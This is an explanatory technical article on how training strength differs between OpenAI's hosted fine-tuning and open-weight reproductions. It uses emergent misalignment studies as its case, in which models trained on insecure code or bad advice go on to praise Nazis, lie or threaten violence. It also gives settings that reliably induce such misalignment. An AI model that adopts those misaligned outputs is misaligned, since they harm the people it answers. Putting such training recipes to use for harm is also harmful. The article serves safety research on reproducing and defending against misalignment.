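# Matching fine-tuning strength between hosted APIs and open-weight reproductions

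## What does a hosted fine-tuning service let you set, and what does it hide?

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained language model on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Companies use it to give a model a house style or a narrow skill. Safety researchers use it to study how particular training material changes a model's behaviour. A prominent example is emergent misalignment, in which a model behaves harmfully in a broad range of situations after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task such as writing insecure code.

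Researchers can run such an experiment through a hosted fine-tuning API or on an open-weight model. A hosted API trains a company's model on the user's data without releasing the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) or the full training recipe. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, so the researcher can choose and measure every training setting. Many papers do both, using GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service and an open-weight model such as Qwen. When the results disagree, the models themselves may differ, or one may have had stronger training. To tell these apart, a researcher has to know how strongly the service trained its model, but the service discloses only part of this information.

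### How fine-tuning works

Each training example is a conversation that includes the reply the model should give. OpenAI's guide to the basic method, *Supervised fine-tuning*, uses ten questions about the weather in ten American cities, each paired with the correct call to a weather function. OpenAI requires at least ten examples and suggests starting with 50.

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the reply it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the cross-entropy loss measures how little probability it gave to the right ones:

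loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(token i | everything before token i)

The sum runs over the N tokens that count toward the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero. A loss of 0.134, the figure in OpenAI's sample record of a training run, corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 87% per correct token.

Training changes the weights to lower the loss. For each batch of examples, the program computes the gradient, which is how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and then updates all the trainable weights at once. Each update is called a step. An epoch is one pass through the dataset, so the number of steps is roughly the number of epochs times the number of examples, divided by the batch size. The learning rate scales how far the weights move at each step.

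Most fine-tuning code uses the Adam optimizer, which keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients and of their squares. To update the weight, Adam divides the first average by the square root of the second. How far a weight moves therefore depends mainly on the learning rate and on how consistently its gradient keeps the same sign, and very little on the gradient's size.

Training can change all of the weights (full fine-tuning) or only a small addition to them. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a common way to do the latter. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose scaled product joins W:

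W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W is n × n, B is n × r and A is r × n, where r is the rank. Alpha (α) is a constant that helps set the scale of the product BA. For n = 4,096 and r = 32, LoRA trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. It also needs a different learning rate, typically about ten times that of full fine-tuning, according to the *LoRA Primer* in the documentation for Tinker, Thinking Machines' training service. A learning rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method it was used with.

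### What an OpenAI job accepts

A user of OpenAI's service uploads a training file and picks a starting model, which may already have been trained as an assistant. According to OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job* reference page, the user can then set the number of epochs (1 to 50), the batch size (1 to 256 examples) and the learning-rate multiplier (any value above zero). Each defaults to "auto". The user can also set a seed, a whole number that fixes the run's random choices. The same seed and settings should give the same result, though OpenAI warns of rare exceptions. If the user adds a validation file, the service also tracks the loss on those examples, which it does not use for training.

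OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* recommends leaving all three numbers unset at first, so that OpenAI can pick defaults based on the size of the dataset. It then suggests adding one or two epochs if the model follows the training data too loosely, removing one or two if its answers lose variety, and raising the learning-rate multiplier if training does not converge.

Safety researchers often take this advice. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 for one epoch with automatic settings, and two open-weight models with rank-32 LoRA. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) trained OpenAI's models for three epochs and left the other settings on automatic. For its open-weight models, it used a LoRA rank of 16 (64 for DeepSeek-V3.1), a learning rate of 1e-4 and a batch size of 32.

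When a job finishes, the service returns a record that includes the values it chose for any setting left on "auto". In OpenAI's guide, the job record for the weather example, submitted with no settings, lists ten epochs, a batch size of 1, a multiplier of 1 and a seed. With ten training examples, that makes 100 steps. Researchers who report only "automatic hyperparameters" are leaving out numbers they could copy from the job record.

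### What the documentation leaves out

OpenAI does not disclose the base learning rate that its learning-rate multiplier scales. Its documentation also omits the schedule (how the learning rate rises and falls over the run), the weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero), whether the service uses full fine-tuning or LoRA, and the rank and alpha if it uses LoRA.

Accounts of the fine-tuning method conflict. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that its GPT models had "full-weight fine-tuning through the OpenAI API". Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning of the same GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models on its own cloud, states in *Customize a model with fine-tuning* that it uses LoRA, but gives no rank. Microsoft is describing its own service, though, and OpenAI may train the same models differently. OpenAI writes that it uses the data to update the model's weights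 and that it saves a "full model checkpoint". That wording fits either method, since a service can merge a LoRA update into the model's weights and save the result. OpenAI's documentation therefore gives no clear support for the full-weight description, and anyone reproducing an OpenAI run should treat the method as unknown.

OpenAI partly documents which tokens count in the loss. In a conversation with several replies, the user can give each assistant message a weight of 1, or a weight of 0 to exclude it from training. This suggests that the service trains on assistant messages by default, but leaves open whether user messages and system instructions also count. OpenAI's older API could include prompt tokens in the loss, with a separate setting for their weight relative to 1.0 for reply tokens. In a reproduction, an open-weight run that counts prompt tokens will show a different loss on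 the same data from one that ignores them, and will spend part of its training learning to predict the prompts.

### How the multiplier lost its definition

For OpenAI's first fine-tunable models (ada, babbage, curie and davinci), the fine-tuning learning rate was the pretraining learning rate times the multiplier. The default multiplier was 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the batch size, and OpenAI suggested trying values between 0.02 and 0.2.

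OpenAI's fine-tuning API then stopped offering the learning rate multiplier for a time. In the developer forum thread *Fine-tuning API hyperparameters*, a user who could find only the number of epochs in the API reference was told that the other parameters were "now handled internally". OpenAI later restored those parameters but not its earlier definition of the multiplier, which it now describes only as a scaling factor for the learning rate. In another forum thread, *Finetuning*, a user who had done well on davinci with a multiplier of 0.16 asked what scale the new one was on. Someone apparently from OpenAI replied that the company's research team had validated the defaults for many uses and that users should experiment from there, but did not give a learning rate.

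Microsoft still publishes the old definition of the multiplier, along with the old range of 0.02 to 0.2. The weather job's multiplier was 1, which under that definition would mean training at the full pretraining rate, five times the top of Microsoft's range. OpenAI may have changed the reference rate, or the higher value may reflect LoRA. Even with a correct definition, we couldn't calculate the actual learning rate, because OpenAI has not published the pretraining rates of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. Multipliers can still be used to compare jobs on the same model, since a job with a multiplier of 2 should have twice the learning rate of a job with a multiplier of 1.

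### What a finished job returns

Besides the model, the user gets a results file with the loss and the token accuracy, which is the share of tokens that the model predicted correctly. The file appears to have one row per step. In the forum thread *Fine Tune GPT-3.5 Results File*, a user described three jobs on GPT-3.5:

| Examples | Epochs | Rows in the file | Examples per row |
|---|---|---|---|
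| 12 | 8 | 96 | 1 |
| 400 | 3 | 1,200 | 1 |
| 4,000 | 3 | 1,500 | 8 |

The user had expected 12,000 rows from the largest job and was puzzled by the jump to eight. The jump fits an automatic batch size of 0.2% of the dataset, which was OpenAI's rule for its older models and is still the rule Microsoft documents. That rule gives 8 for 4,000 examples and less than 1 for the two smaller datasets, so their batch size stays at 1. This is one user's report about an older model, and OpenAI may have changed the rule since, but counting the rows is an easy way to check how many steps a job took.

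OpenAI also offers checkpoints, which are usable copies of the model from partway through training. The service saves one at the end of every epoch and keeps the last three. According to OpenAI's *Checkpoints*, each comes with its step number, and with loss and token accuracy for the training and validation data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) looks for the point at which stopping early avoids emergent misalignment. It gives two reasons for not applying its method to GPT-4o, that the API returns only the final model and that it shows no loss curves, but OpenAI's documentation contradicts both.

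So a three-epoch job yields two intermediate models and the final one. A ten-epoch job also yields three models, because the checkpoints from its first seven epochs are no longer available. A one-epoch job has no intermediate checkpoint, so the paper's first complaint is right in practice for runs of that length. OpenAI states no exception for particular models, and nothing in its guide rules out GPT-4o. The guide now lists the GPT-4.1 family for supervised fine-tuning, and its sample checkpoint comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

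On Microsoft's service, a user can get a model from the middle of an epoch by pausing a running job, which produces a deployable checkpoint once the safety evaluations finish. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* reference also lists pausing and resuming but doesn't mention a checkpoint. Another way is to split the dataset, train on the first part, and start a second job from the resulting model, which OpenAI permits. The second job presumably restarts the learning-rate schedule and Adam's running averages, so the final model differs slightly from one trained in a single job.

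After training, OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model on 13 categories of harmful output, such as hate, violence and advice on illicit acts, and blocks deployment if too many responses in any category fail. If stronger training makes a model more likely to fail, this could bias research on harmful fine-tuning, because the hosted runs that get published will tend to be the milder ones.

### Services that disclose more

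Together AI, which trains open-weight models for its customers, lets them set most of the training parameters that OpenAI hides. Jobs use LoRA by default. Customers can set an absolute learning rate, its schedule and warm-up, the weight decay, the LoRA rank and alpha, which parts of the model get LoRA matrices, and whether user messages count in the loss. Together packs several examples into one sequence to save computation, and warns that the effective batch size may therefore differ from the one requested.

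| | OpenAI | Microsoft, for OpenAI's models | Together AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | multiplier on an undisclosed rate | multiplier on the pretraining rate, itself undisclosed | absolute value |
| Full fine-tuning or LoRA | undisclosed | LoRA | user's choice |
| Rank and alpha | undisclosed | undisclosed | user's choice |
| Schedule and weight decay | undisclosed | undisclosed | user's choice |
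| Loss on user messages | undisclosed | undisclosed | user's choice |
| Checkpoints | one per epoch, last three kept | the same, plus one at a pause | user sets the number |
| Weights to download | no | no | yes |

Tinker also lets the user choose the learning rate, and its default LoRA rank is 32. Thinking Machines supplies a function that converts a full fine-tuning rate into a LoRA rate, currently by multiplying it by ten. Its LoRA formula, W′ = W + BA, has no alpha, so a user cannot copy every setting from a recipe that specifies alpha.

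### The closing of OpenAI's service

OpenAI is shutting down its fine-tuning service in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it cut off those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create jobs until 6 January 2027. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their mini versions and all fine-tuned versions of these models shut down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI announced the 14 January date on 14 October 2026, and its deprecations page, which has notices as recent as 10 November, still lists the same timeline.

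Microsoft has a separate schedule for ending support. As of mid-2026, it planned to let existing customers train GPT-4o until at least 1 April 2027 and GPT-4.1 until at least 14 April, and to run the resulting models until October 2027. Microsoft had already extended the GPT-4o training date. In February, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, promised training only until the end of September 2026.

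A team that already fine-tunes on Microsoft's cloud can therefore still produce new hosted runs in early 2027, though Microsoft's fine-tuning recipe may differ from OpenAI's. The models behind published OpenAI results have no such extension. Anyone who wants to query them again, or record the probabilities they assign, has until 14 January.

### Nominal settings and dose

With OpenAI's service, an open-weight reproduction can't copy most of the hosted run's nominal settings (the hyperparameters as written down, such as learning rate, rank, batch size and epochs), and the ones a paper does report can mislead. *Alignment Forecasting* used datasets of 1,000 examples, so one epoch at its open-weight batch size of 32 is about 31 steps. If OpenAI's automatic choice still follows the 0.2% rule, the hosted batch size was 2 and one epoch was 500 steps. It is unknown whether the rule still holds, but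 two runs with the same number of epochs could differ sixteenfold in steps.

Even if OpenAI published its full fine-tuning recipe, copying it would not guarantee equally strong training, because the hosted and open-weight models differ in size and weights. One may already predict the training data well while the other predicts it poorly. The same settings can therefore change one model a lot and another very little.

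To compare a hosted fine-tuning run with an open one, a researcher needs to know the dose, which is how strongly each run changed the model, measured on the model rather than inferred from the run's settings. A dose measure is a quantity that the researcher can compute for both runs and use to match them. Three candidates are the training loss, the KL divergence from the starting model (how far the fine-tuned model's output probabilities have moved) and behaviour on benchmarks. Two runs that match on one measure may differ on another.

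Comparisons within a single model are safer than comparisons between models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, with the same recipe for both. The two versions of GPT-4.1 shared OpenAI's hidden settings, so those settings cannot explain a difference between them. A difference between GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 in the same study could come from the training recipes, since GPT-4.1's was undisclosed and Qwen3 was trained with rank-32 LoRA on Tinker.

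## How much can a safety result change when only training strength changes?

Emergent misalignment is a useful test case because many researchers have trained models on the same insecure code, at very different strengths, and have disagreed about why the results differ. Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Open-weight models trained on the same examples did so far less often, and some later work attributes the difference to the models themselves. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which trains a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, notes that open models appear far less prone to emergent misalignment than GPT-4o, and infers that its own training data would have a substantially larger effect on frontier models. That inference loses its support if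 the difference arose because GPT-4o was trained more strongly.

Within a single model, training strength can determine whether misalignment shows up at all. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, a lower learning rate removed about three quarters of the effect from GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-V3.1 went from no detectable misalignment to the worst result of twelve open models in about 35 training steps. It is harder to tell whether training strength also explains the differences between models.

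### The GPT-4o run and its open-weight counterparts

The original dataset has 6,000 coding requests, each paired with a reply that contains a security flaw and doesn't mention it. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on it for one epoch with a batch size of 4 and a learning-rate multiplier of 2, which makes 1,500 steps. An Alignment Forum post, *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, repeated the run with the same settings. The original paper had called these the defaults, but the post notes that OpenAI has since changed its defaults, so a run left on automatic settings no longer matches the original. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) and *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente) both set the old values explicitly.

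The usual settings for open models are LoRA with rank 32, alpha 64 and a learning rate of 1e-5, for one epoch. The blog post *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)* lists and reuses these settings. Other researchers keep the rank but change many of the other settings. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) uses a learning rate ten times higher. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trains its models of 7 to 20 billion parameters for two epochs, but trains its 70-billion-parameter models for seven epochs at a lower learning rate so that training converges stably.

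| Work | Models | Learning rate | Batch size | Epochs | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)* | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1e-5 | 4 | 1 | 1,500 |
| *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* | several open models | 1e-4 | 16 | 1 | about 257 |
| *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* | Qwen3-235B, Qwen3.5-397B | 2e-4 | 4 | 1 | about 1,500 |
| *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* | 7–20B | 1e-5 | 1–2 | 2 | not given |
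| *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* | twelve models, 4B–671B | set per model, not given | 128 | 1 | 43 |

All five use rank 32. Since OpenAI keeps its learning rate secret, nobody can say which row comes closest to the GPT-4o run.

### How large is the gap?

Betley and colleagues found that after training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the open model that showed the effect most clearly, about 6% of the time. They measured both rates on eight free-form questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. The Qwen model also gave incoherent answers 33% of the time. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ordinary chat version of the same model did not become misaligned from insecure code. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, a FAR.AI project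 that varied the LoRA rank, reports only around 2% misaligned answers, with a peak at middle ranks.

Betley and colleagues chose those eight questions after seeing which ones gave interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, GPT-4o's rate was only 6%. A commenter on the post by Turner and colleagues put the Qwen rate at 4 to 5% on both sets, which would leave a gap of one or two points on the questions fixed in advance. Much of the larger gap comes from a few questions on which GPT-4o does especially badly. The commenter thought the open results should count as a failed replication, but one of the post's authors replied that this depends on how broad misalignment has to be before it counts as emergent.

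GPT-4o's rate also varies between experiments. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment for *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 7.5% of its answers to the eight questions were misaligned, compared with 0.2% for a version trained on secure code. The 7.5% rate is close to the open Qwen model's. Some of the drop from 20% may come from a different judge, since the paper scores its main benchmark with Claude Haiku 4.5 and the original study used GPT-4o. Weaker training may also have contributed if Schreiber and Goldstein used OpenAI's newer defaults, but the paper gives neither the batch size nor the multiplier for this run.

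### Twelve open models and 43 steps

Schreiber and Goldstein also ran the broadest test of open models on insecure code. They trained twelve models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples each for one epoch with rank 32 and alpha 64. They also trained a counterpart of each model on secure code, because any fine-tuning can damage a model's behaviour a little, and only the extra damage from insecure code counts as emergent misalignment. They repeated nearly every run with a second random seed.

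To measure misalignment, they wrote 240 unfinished sentences on themes such as deception, violence and self-preservation. Each model completed every sentence three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned. In one sentence, someone betrays the speaker's trust. The speaker would "end the friendship" in the completion from DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code, but would hunt the person down with a gun in the completion from the version trained on insecure code. A model showed emergent misalignment if its insecure version scored significantly lower than its secure version, and the effect counted as consistent if it appeared with both seeds.

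Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B met that standard. Three more models showed the effect with one seed. The table gives the gap in points between the secure and insecure versions, with an asterisk where it was significant. It also gives the last checkpoint at which the gap was not yet significant.

| Model | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed | Last step without a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
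| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | 3.06* | 4.42* | 8 and 8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* | 24 and 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (671B) | 1.34 | 2.29* | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* | 28 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* | 32 |

Across these twelve models and GPT-4o, the gap grew with the number of parameters (r = 0.67, p = 0.012). Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that size strongly predicts the severity of the effect, possibly with a threshold around 200 billion parameters. Others have begun to cite the count as a finding about models. For instance, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes it as consistent misalignment in 2 of 12 open models, concentrated at the largest sizes.

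The checkpoints led to the paper's other main claim, that misalignment comes from training on after the model has learned the task. Schreiber and Goldstein measured task learning by how insecure the model's code had become:

task progress = (initial security score − current score) / (initial security score − final score)

On average, a model had made 93% of its task progress by the last checkpoint without significant misalignment. In five of the seven runs that ended up misaligned, stopping at that checkpoint would have kept at least 90% of the task progress. Over the course of training, task progress was almost uncorrelated with the alignment score (mean r = 0.07) but correlated much more strongly with accuracy on TruthfulQA (mean r = 0.62), a set of questions that many people answer with common misconceptions.

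Here, "safe" means that 720 completions per version showed no significant gap, so a safe checkpoint may still have a gap too small to detect with that sample. The late onset is still clear in DeepSeek-V3.1, where the gap stayed near zero until step 8 and then widened sharply.

On GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate instead of stopping early. The paper writes the new rate as "0.03×", apparently 0.03 times the default. The gap between the insecure and secure versions shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56, a reduction of 76.5%, while the model kept 97.7% of its task performance. (If 0.03 was instead the value they entered as the multiplier, and the default was 2, they cut the rate by a factor of about 67, not 33.)

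### Is it size or dose?

The GPT-4o result makes the paper's conclusion about size harder to accept. Its gap of 0.56 points is smaller than the 0.99-point gap that fell just short of significance in Llama-3.1-70B. If GPT-4o had been an open model trained at the lower rate, it might well have been classed among the models without consistent misalignment, even though its parameter count would have been the same.

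The open runs also made only 43 updates, compared with about 1,500 in the original API run, although both used each example once. Each open update averaged over 128 examples instead of 4, which made its gradient less noisy, so the open training was not 35 times weaker. But Adam limits how far each step can move a weight, and the open runs took far fewer steps. By the same rough count, the reduced-rate GPT-4o run was very close to the open runs. Its 1,500 steps at 0.03 of the usual rate add up to about 45 steps at the full rate, or fewer if the batch was larger than 4.

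If 43 steps were too few, the experiment understates misalignment in the open models, and "2 of 12" is too low. The checkpoints show some sign of this. The three models with an effect on one seed reached significance only after step 28, 32 or 36, so their misalignment was just appearing when training stopped. A longer run might have added them to the consistent group, perhaps along with others that showed nothing by step 43.

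The learning rates could overturn this argument. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* says that "established scaling heuristics" set the rate for each model, but it doesn't name the heuristics or the rates. At 3.5e-4, 43 steps would give about as much training as 1,500 steps at the usual 1e-5, and 3.5e-4 is not far above the 2e-4 that Costa and Vicente used. The open models may therefore have had at least as much training as the usual recipe gives.

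The interpretation also depends on how the heuristic adjusts the learning rate for model size. If it gives large models lower rates, as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* does at 70 billion parameters, then DeepSeek-V3.1 changed the most despite taking smaller steps, which strengthens the case that size matters. If it gives them higher rates, or if large models react more to the same rate, the correlation may reflect training strength instead. Schreiber and Goldstein have evidence that models do react differently. Models that started out better aligned lost more alignment during insecure training (r = −0.60), but starting alignment did not predict the gap between the insecure and secure versions (r = −0.15). They suspect that well-aligned models may be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind, which would mean that the same recipe trains some models more strongly than others.

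Their measure of task learning can't show whether a model was trained weakly or strongly. It divides the change so far by the run's own total change, so every run ends at 100%, however much insecure coding the model learned.

GPT-4o is also hard to compare with the other twelve models in the correlation. Its size is an outside estimate of 200 billion parameters, and its training used OpenAI's recipe rather than the one the others shared. Schreiber and Goldstein warn that thirteen models are few, that the two largest effects may drive the result, and that differences between model families could explain it.

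Still, Schreiber and Goldstein's reading has considerable support. DeepSeek-V3.1 became misaligned soon after step 8, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed no significant gap after the whole run. They also trained the same twelve models on reckless medical advice, and all twelve became misaligned, most of them within about five steps. So their training was strong enough to change even the small models' alignment scores, at least with data closer to the test questions. The correlation with size was stronger on the medical data (r = 0.90), but it isn't fully independent of the first correlation, because any link between model size and learning rate would presumably have carried over from the code runs.

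Other groups' results on insecure code are also consistent with a real difference between models. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study by Chua and colleagues that found no emergent misalignment from insecure code in Qwen3-32B. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which compares eight open models across thirteen datasets, reports a case where the misalignment rate rose only from 13.5% to 13.7%, although training had converged and the LoRA weights were active during testing. Convergence doesn't show that training was equally strong, but it makes a failed or barely started run unlikely. Hosted models also differ from one another. With the same batch size, epochs and learning-rate multiplier, GPT-4.1 fell to an alignment score of 41.9 out of 100 in Costa and Vicente's tests, while GPT-4o fell only to 67.7. Dubiński and colleagues also found GPT-4.1 more misaligned than GPT-4o. Training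 strength may still have differed in Costa and Vicente's comparison, because OpenAI may apply the multiplier to a different hidden rate for each model.

Models probably differ in how easily insecure code misaligns them. But the evidence for a size threshold at 200 billion parameters comes from runs whose training strength nobody outside the project can check, and nearly half of the misaligned runs became misaligned in the last third of training. The 2-of-12 count is therefore known to hold for only one training recipe. Training the smaller models for longer, or at several learning rates, would directly test whether they stay aligned.

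### Small models trained on other data

Turner and colleagues produced stronger misalignment in small open models, mainly by changing the training data. They replaced insecure code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for dangerous sports. Qwen2.5-32B then gave misaligned answers 18% to 39% of the time, and fewer than 1% of its answers were incoherent. The coding model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 6% of the time. All nine Qwen, Gemma and Llama models they tested, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, became misaligned on each of the three datasets. Even Llama-1B gave misaligned answers up to 9% of the time.

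So there is no general size threshold for emergent misalignment. There could still be one for insecure code, which is much further from the test questions than bad advice is. The commenter on the post objected that bad medical advice is closer to bad relationship advice than insecure code is to either.

Turner and colleagues also got misalignment from a single rank-1 LoRA matrix pair in one layer of Qwen2.5-14B, but only after raising the learning rate and the LoRA scale. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which follows their setup, gives the values as a learning rate of 2e-5 and an alpha of 256, compared with 1e-5 and 64 for rank 32. With the higher settings, the rank-1 adapter produced misaligned answers 9.5% of the time after training on sports advice, 16% on medical advice and 21.5% on financial advice. Full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-14B reached 36% in one epoch, while the similarly sized Gemma-3-12B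 needed three epochs to reach 10%. Because Gemma was less misaligned even after more training, this is better evidence for a real difference between the models than a comparison at equal epochs would be.

Evidence on how model size affects misalignment is mixed below 32 billion parameters. Turner and colleagues saw a weak tendency for larger models to be more misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein report a correlation of −0.63 for Craig Dickson's *The Devil in the Details* (2025), which covers models from 1 to 32 billion parameters, and they read it as larger models being less misaligned. The correlation was not significant (p = 0.07), and the test had only about an even chance of detecting a real effect. Because Dickson found low rates of misalignment at every size, Schreiber and Goldstein argue that his result is compatible with a threshold at 200 billion parameters. It is equally compatible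 with training that was too weak at every size, or with no relationship between size and misalignment.

### When the open model gets the stronger training

A mismatch can also go the other way, with the open model trained harder than the hosted one. Costa and Vicente gave GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B the same number of epochs and the same batch size, and chose a learning rate of 2e-4 for Qwen, twenty times the usual open recipe. The runs on secure code, which should do little harm, suggest that this was a much larger dose. Coherence, which GPT-4o scored from 0 to 100, changed as follows:

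| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 98.4 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 98.8 | 45.6 | 51.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.0 | 28.1 | 7.4 |

GPT-4o kept almost all its coherence after fine-tuning, but Qwen3 lost about half, even when trained on harmless code. Qwen3's low alignment score of 61.0 after insecure training therefore partly reflects a more general breakdown. This difference isn't apparent from the alignment scores alone, since GPT-4o scored a similar 67.7 after insecure training.

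Costa and Vicente excluded DeepSeek-V3.1 from their main analysis because it answered most questions with code, and the judge could score only 18 of 240 responses from the version trained on insecure code. They concluded that the model is broadly sensitive to fine-tuning. But Schreiber and Goldstein found their clearest case of emergent misalignment in the same model, also using rank-32 LoRA on insecure and secure code. Their run made 43 updates, while Costa and Vicente's made about 1,500. This difference in training strength is an obvious possible explanation for the different results, but the two teams also tested the model differently. One asked open questions, while the other used sentence completions and excluded answers that the judge had marked as code. Dubiński and colleagues also got interpretable results from DeepSeek-V3.1 when they trained it on insecure code mixed with ordinary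 chat.

Costa and Vicente also ran milder training on harmful and harmless advice, with a learning rate of 1e-5 and a batch size of 16. They had two Qwen models fill in a questionnaire repeatedly while playing various characters, and measured how stable the answers were. Training on harmless medical advice cut stability by 26%. In the earlier runs on secure code, which used the higher learning rate, stability fell by an average of 60% across four models. Both datasets were benign, and the stronger training reduced stability by more than twice as much, but the data and models also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training strength.

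Copying a learning rate does not guarantee the same outcome. *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)* used the original rank, alpha and learning rate on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but stored the frozen weights in 4-bit precision to fit them on one rented GPU. The model trained on insecure code answered 57% of unrelated questions with code, and the model trained on secure code did so for 54%. One response to a question about how to make a quick buck was a web application. The judge marked 18% of the insecure model's answers and 12% of the secure model's as misaligned, but most of that difference disappeared once the code answers were removed. The post suggests that the lower precision changed the training. It also suggests that emergent misalignment may need full fine-tuning, but the LoRA results of Turner and colleagues contradict this.

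### Conclusions about data and defences

Training strength can distort comparisons between datasets as well as between model sizes. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, point out that many claims about which datasets cause the most misalignment overlook simple settings such as the learning rate. In most of their runs, misalignment rose as training loss fell. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules and found none that learned the data equally well while leaving the model meaningfully better aligned. A dataset may therefore seem harmless only because the model had not yet learned it very well.

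The same problem affects tests of defences. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) tries to prevent emergent misalignment by penalising changes in selected internal features during training. The method works for one epoch, but misalignment returns when training continues on the same data, even with the penalty still in place. Someone who tested the defence for only one epoch would therefore call it a success. The longer runs used a constant learning rate of 3.75e-5 instead of one that fell from 7.5e-5 to zero, so that the first epoch would move the model about as far as the original one-epoch runs had.

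## How do you convert epochs, batch size and a learning-rate multiplier into an open-model recipe?

The record of a finished OpenAI fine-tuning job lists its epochs, batch size and learning-rate multiplier. A researcher can use the same epochs and batch size for an open-weight model, and these determine the number of steps for a given dataset. The multiplier can't be copied because it scales a base learning rate that OpenAI doesn't disclose, so the researcher has to estimate an absolute learning rate for the open-weight run.

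### What carries over

steps = examples × epochs / batch size

For the original GPT-4o run on insecure code, this gives 6,000 × 1 / 4 = 1,500 steps. When the division leaves a remainder, training code usually runs a smaller last batch, so 5,400 examples in batches of 128 take 43 steps, not 42.

When training a large open model, the hosted API's batch size may not fit in GPU memory. The usual solution is gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients from several small batches before updating the weights. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) trains Qwen2.5-7B on batches of four examples and updates the weights after every four batches, so its effective batch size is 16. Each weight update counts as one step, so a reproduction that copied the batch size of 4 but not the accumulation would take four times as many steps.

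You can copy the order of the examples only if the service reads the file from top to bottom. If it shuffles them, the seed makes the hosted run repeatable, but you can't tell from it what order the service used. It then makes sense to train the open model with several orders to see how much the order matters.

### How far a weight can move

Adam's update, which *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) writes out for a single weight, is roughly

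change in weight = −learning rate × average(g) / (√average(g²) + ε)

where g is the weight's gradient at recent steps and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If g is the same at every step, the fraction is 1 and the weight moves by exactly the learning rate, however large or small g is. If g varies from batch to batch, the positive and negative values partly cancel in the top average but not in the bottom one. With noise three times as large as the average gradient, for example, the fraction is about 0.3.

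So a weight moves by at most about the learning rate per step, and the sum of the learning rates over a run, called the cumulative learning rate, is a rough upper limit on how far the weight can move. For 1,500 steps at a constant 1e-5, this sum is 0.015. However, with Adam's usual settings, a weight whose gradient has long been zero can move by about three times the learning rate in one step when a large gradient arrives.

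With LoRA, the limit applies to the entries of the small matrices A and B, and the change in the model depends on their product. B starts at zero, and in a layer with 4,096 inputs, standard LoRA code starts the entries of A at random values of up to about 0.016. A run with a cumulative rate of 0.015 can therefore move the entries of A by about their starting size.

### Warmup and decay

Most recipes raise the learning rate from near zero during a short warmup and then lower it, and the rate a paper reports is normally the peak. Linear and cosine decay to zero both average half the peak, so the cumulative rate is half what it would be if the rate stayed at the peak. With linear decay, the 1,500-step run would total 0.0075.

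The recipe in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* has a peak of 1e-4, five warmup steps and linear decay. On 6,000 examples it would take 375 steps, with a cumulative rate of about 0.019. Its peak is ten times the 1e-5 of the usual open recipe, but its cumulative rate is only about a quarter higher than that of 1,500 constant steps. (It also scales the LoRA product more strongly than the usual formula, so the two runs still wouldn't be equally strong.)

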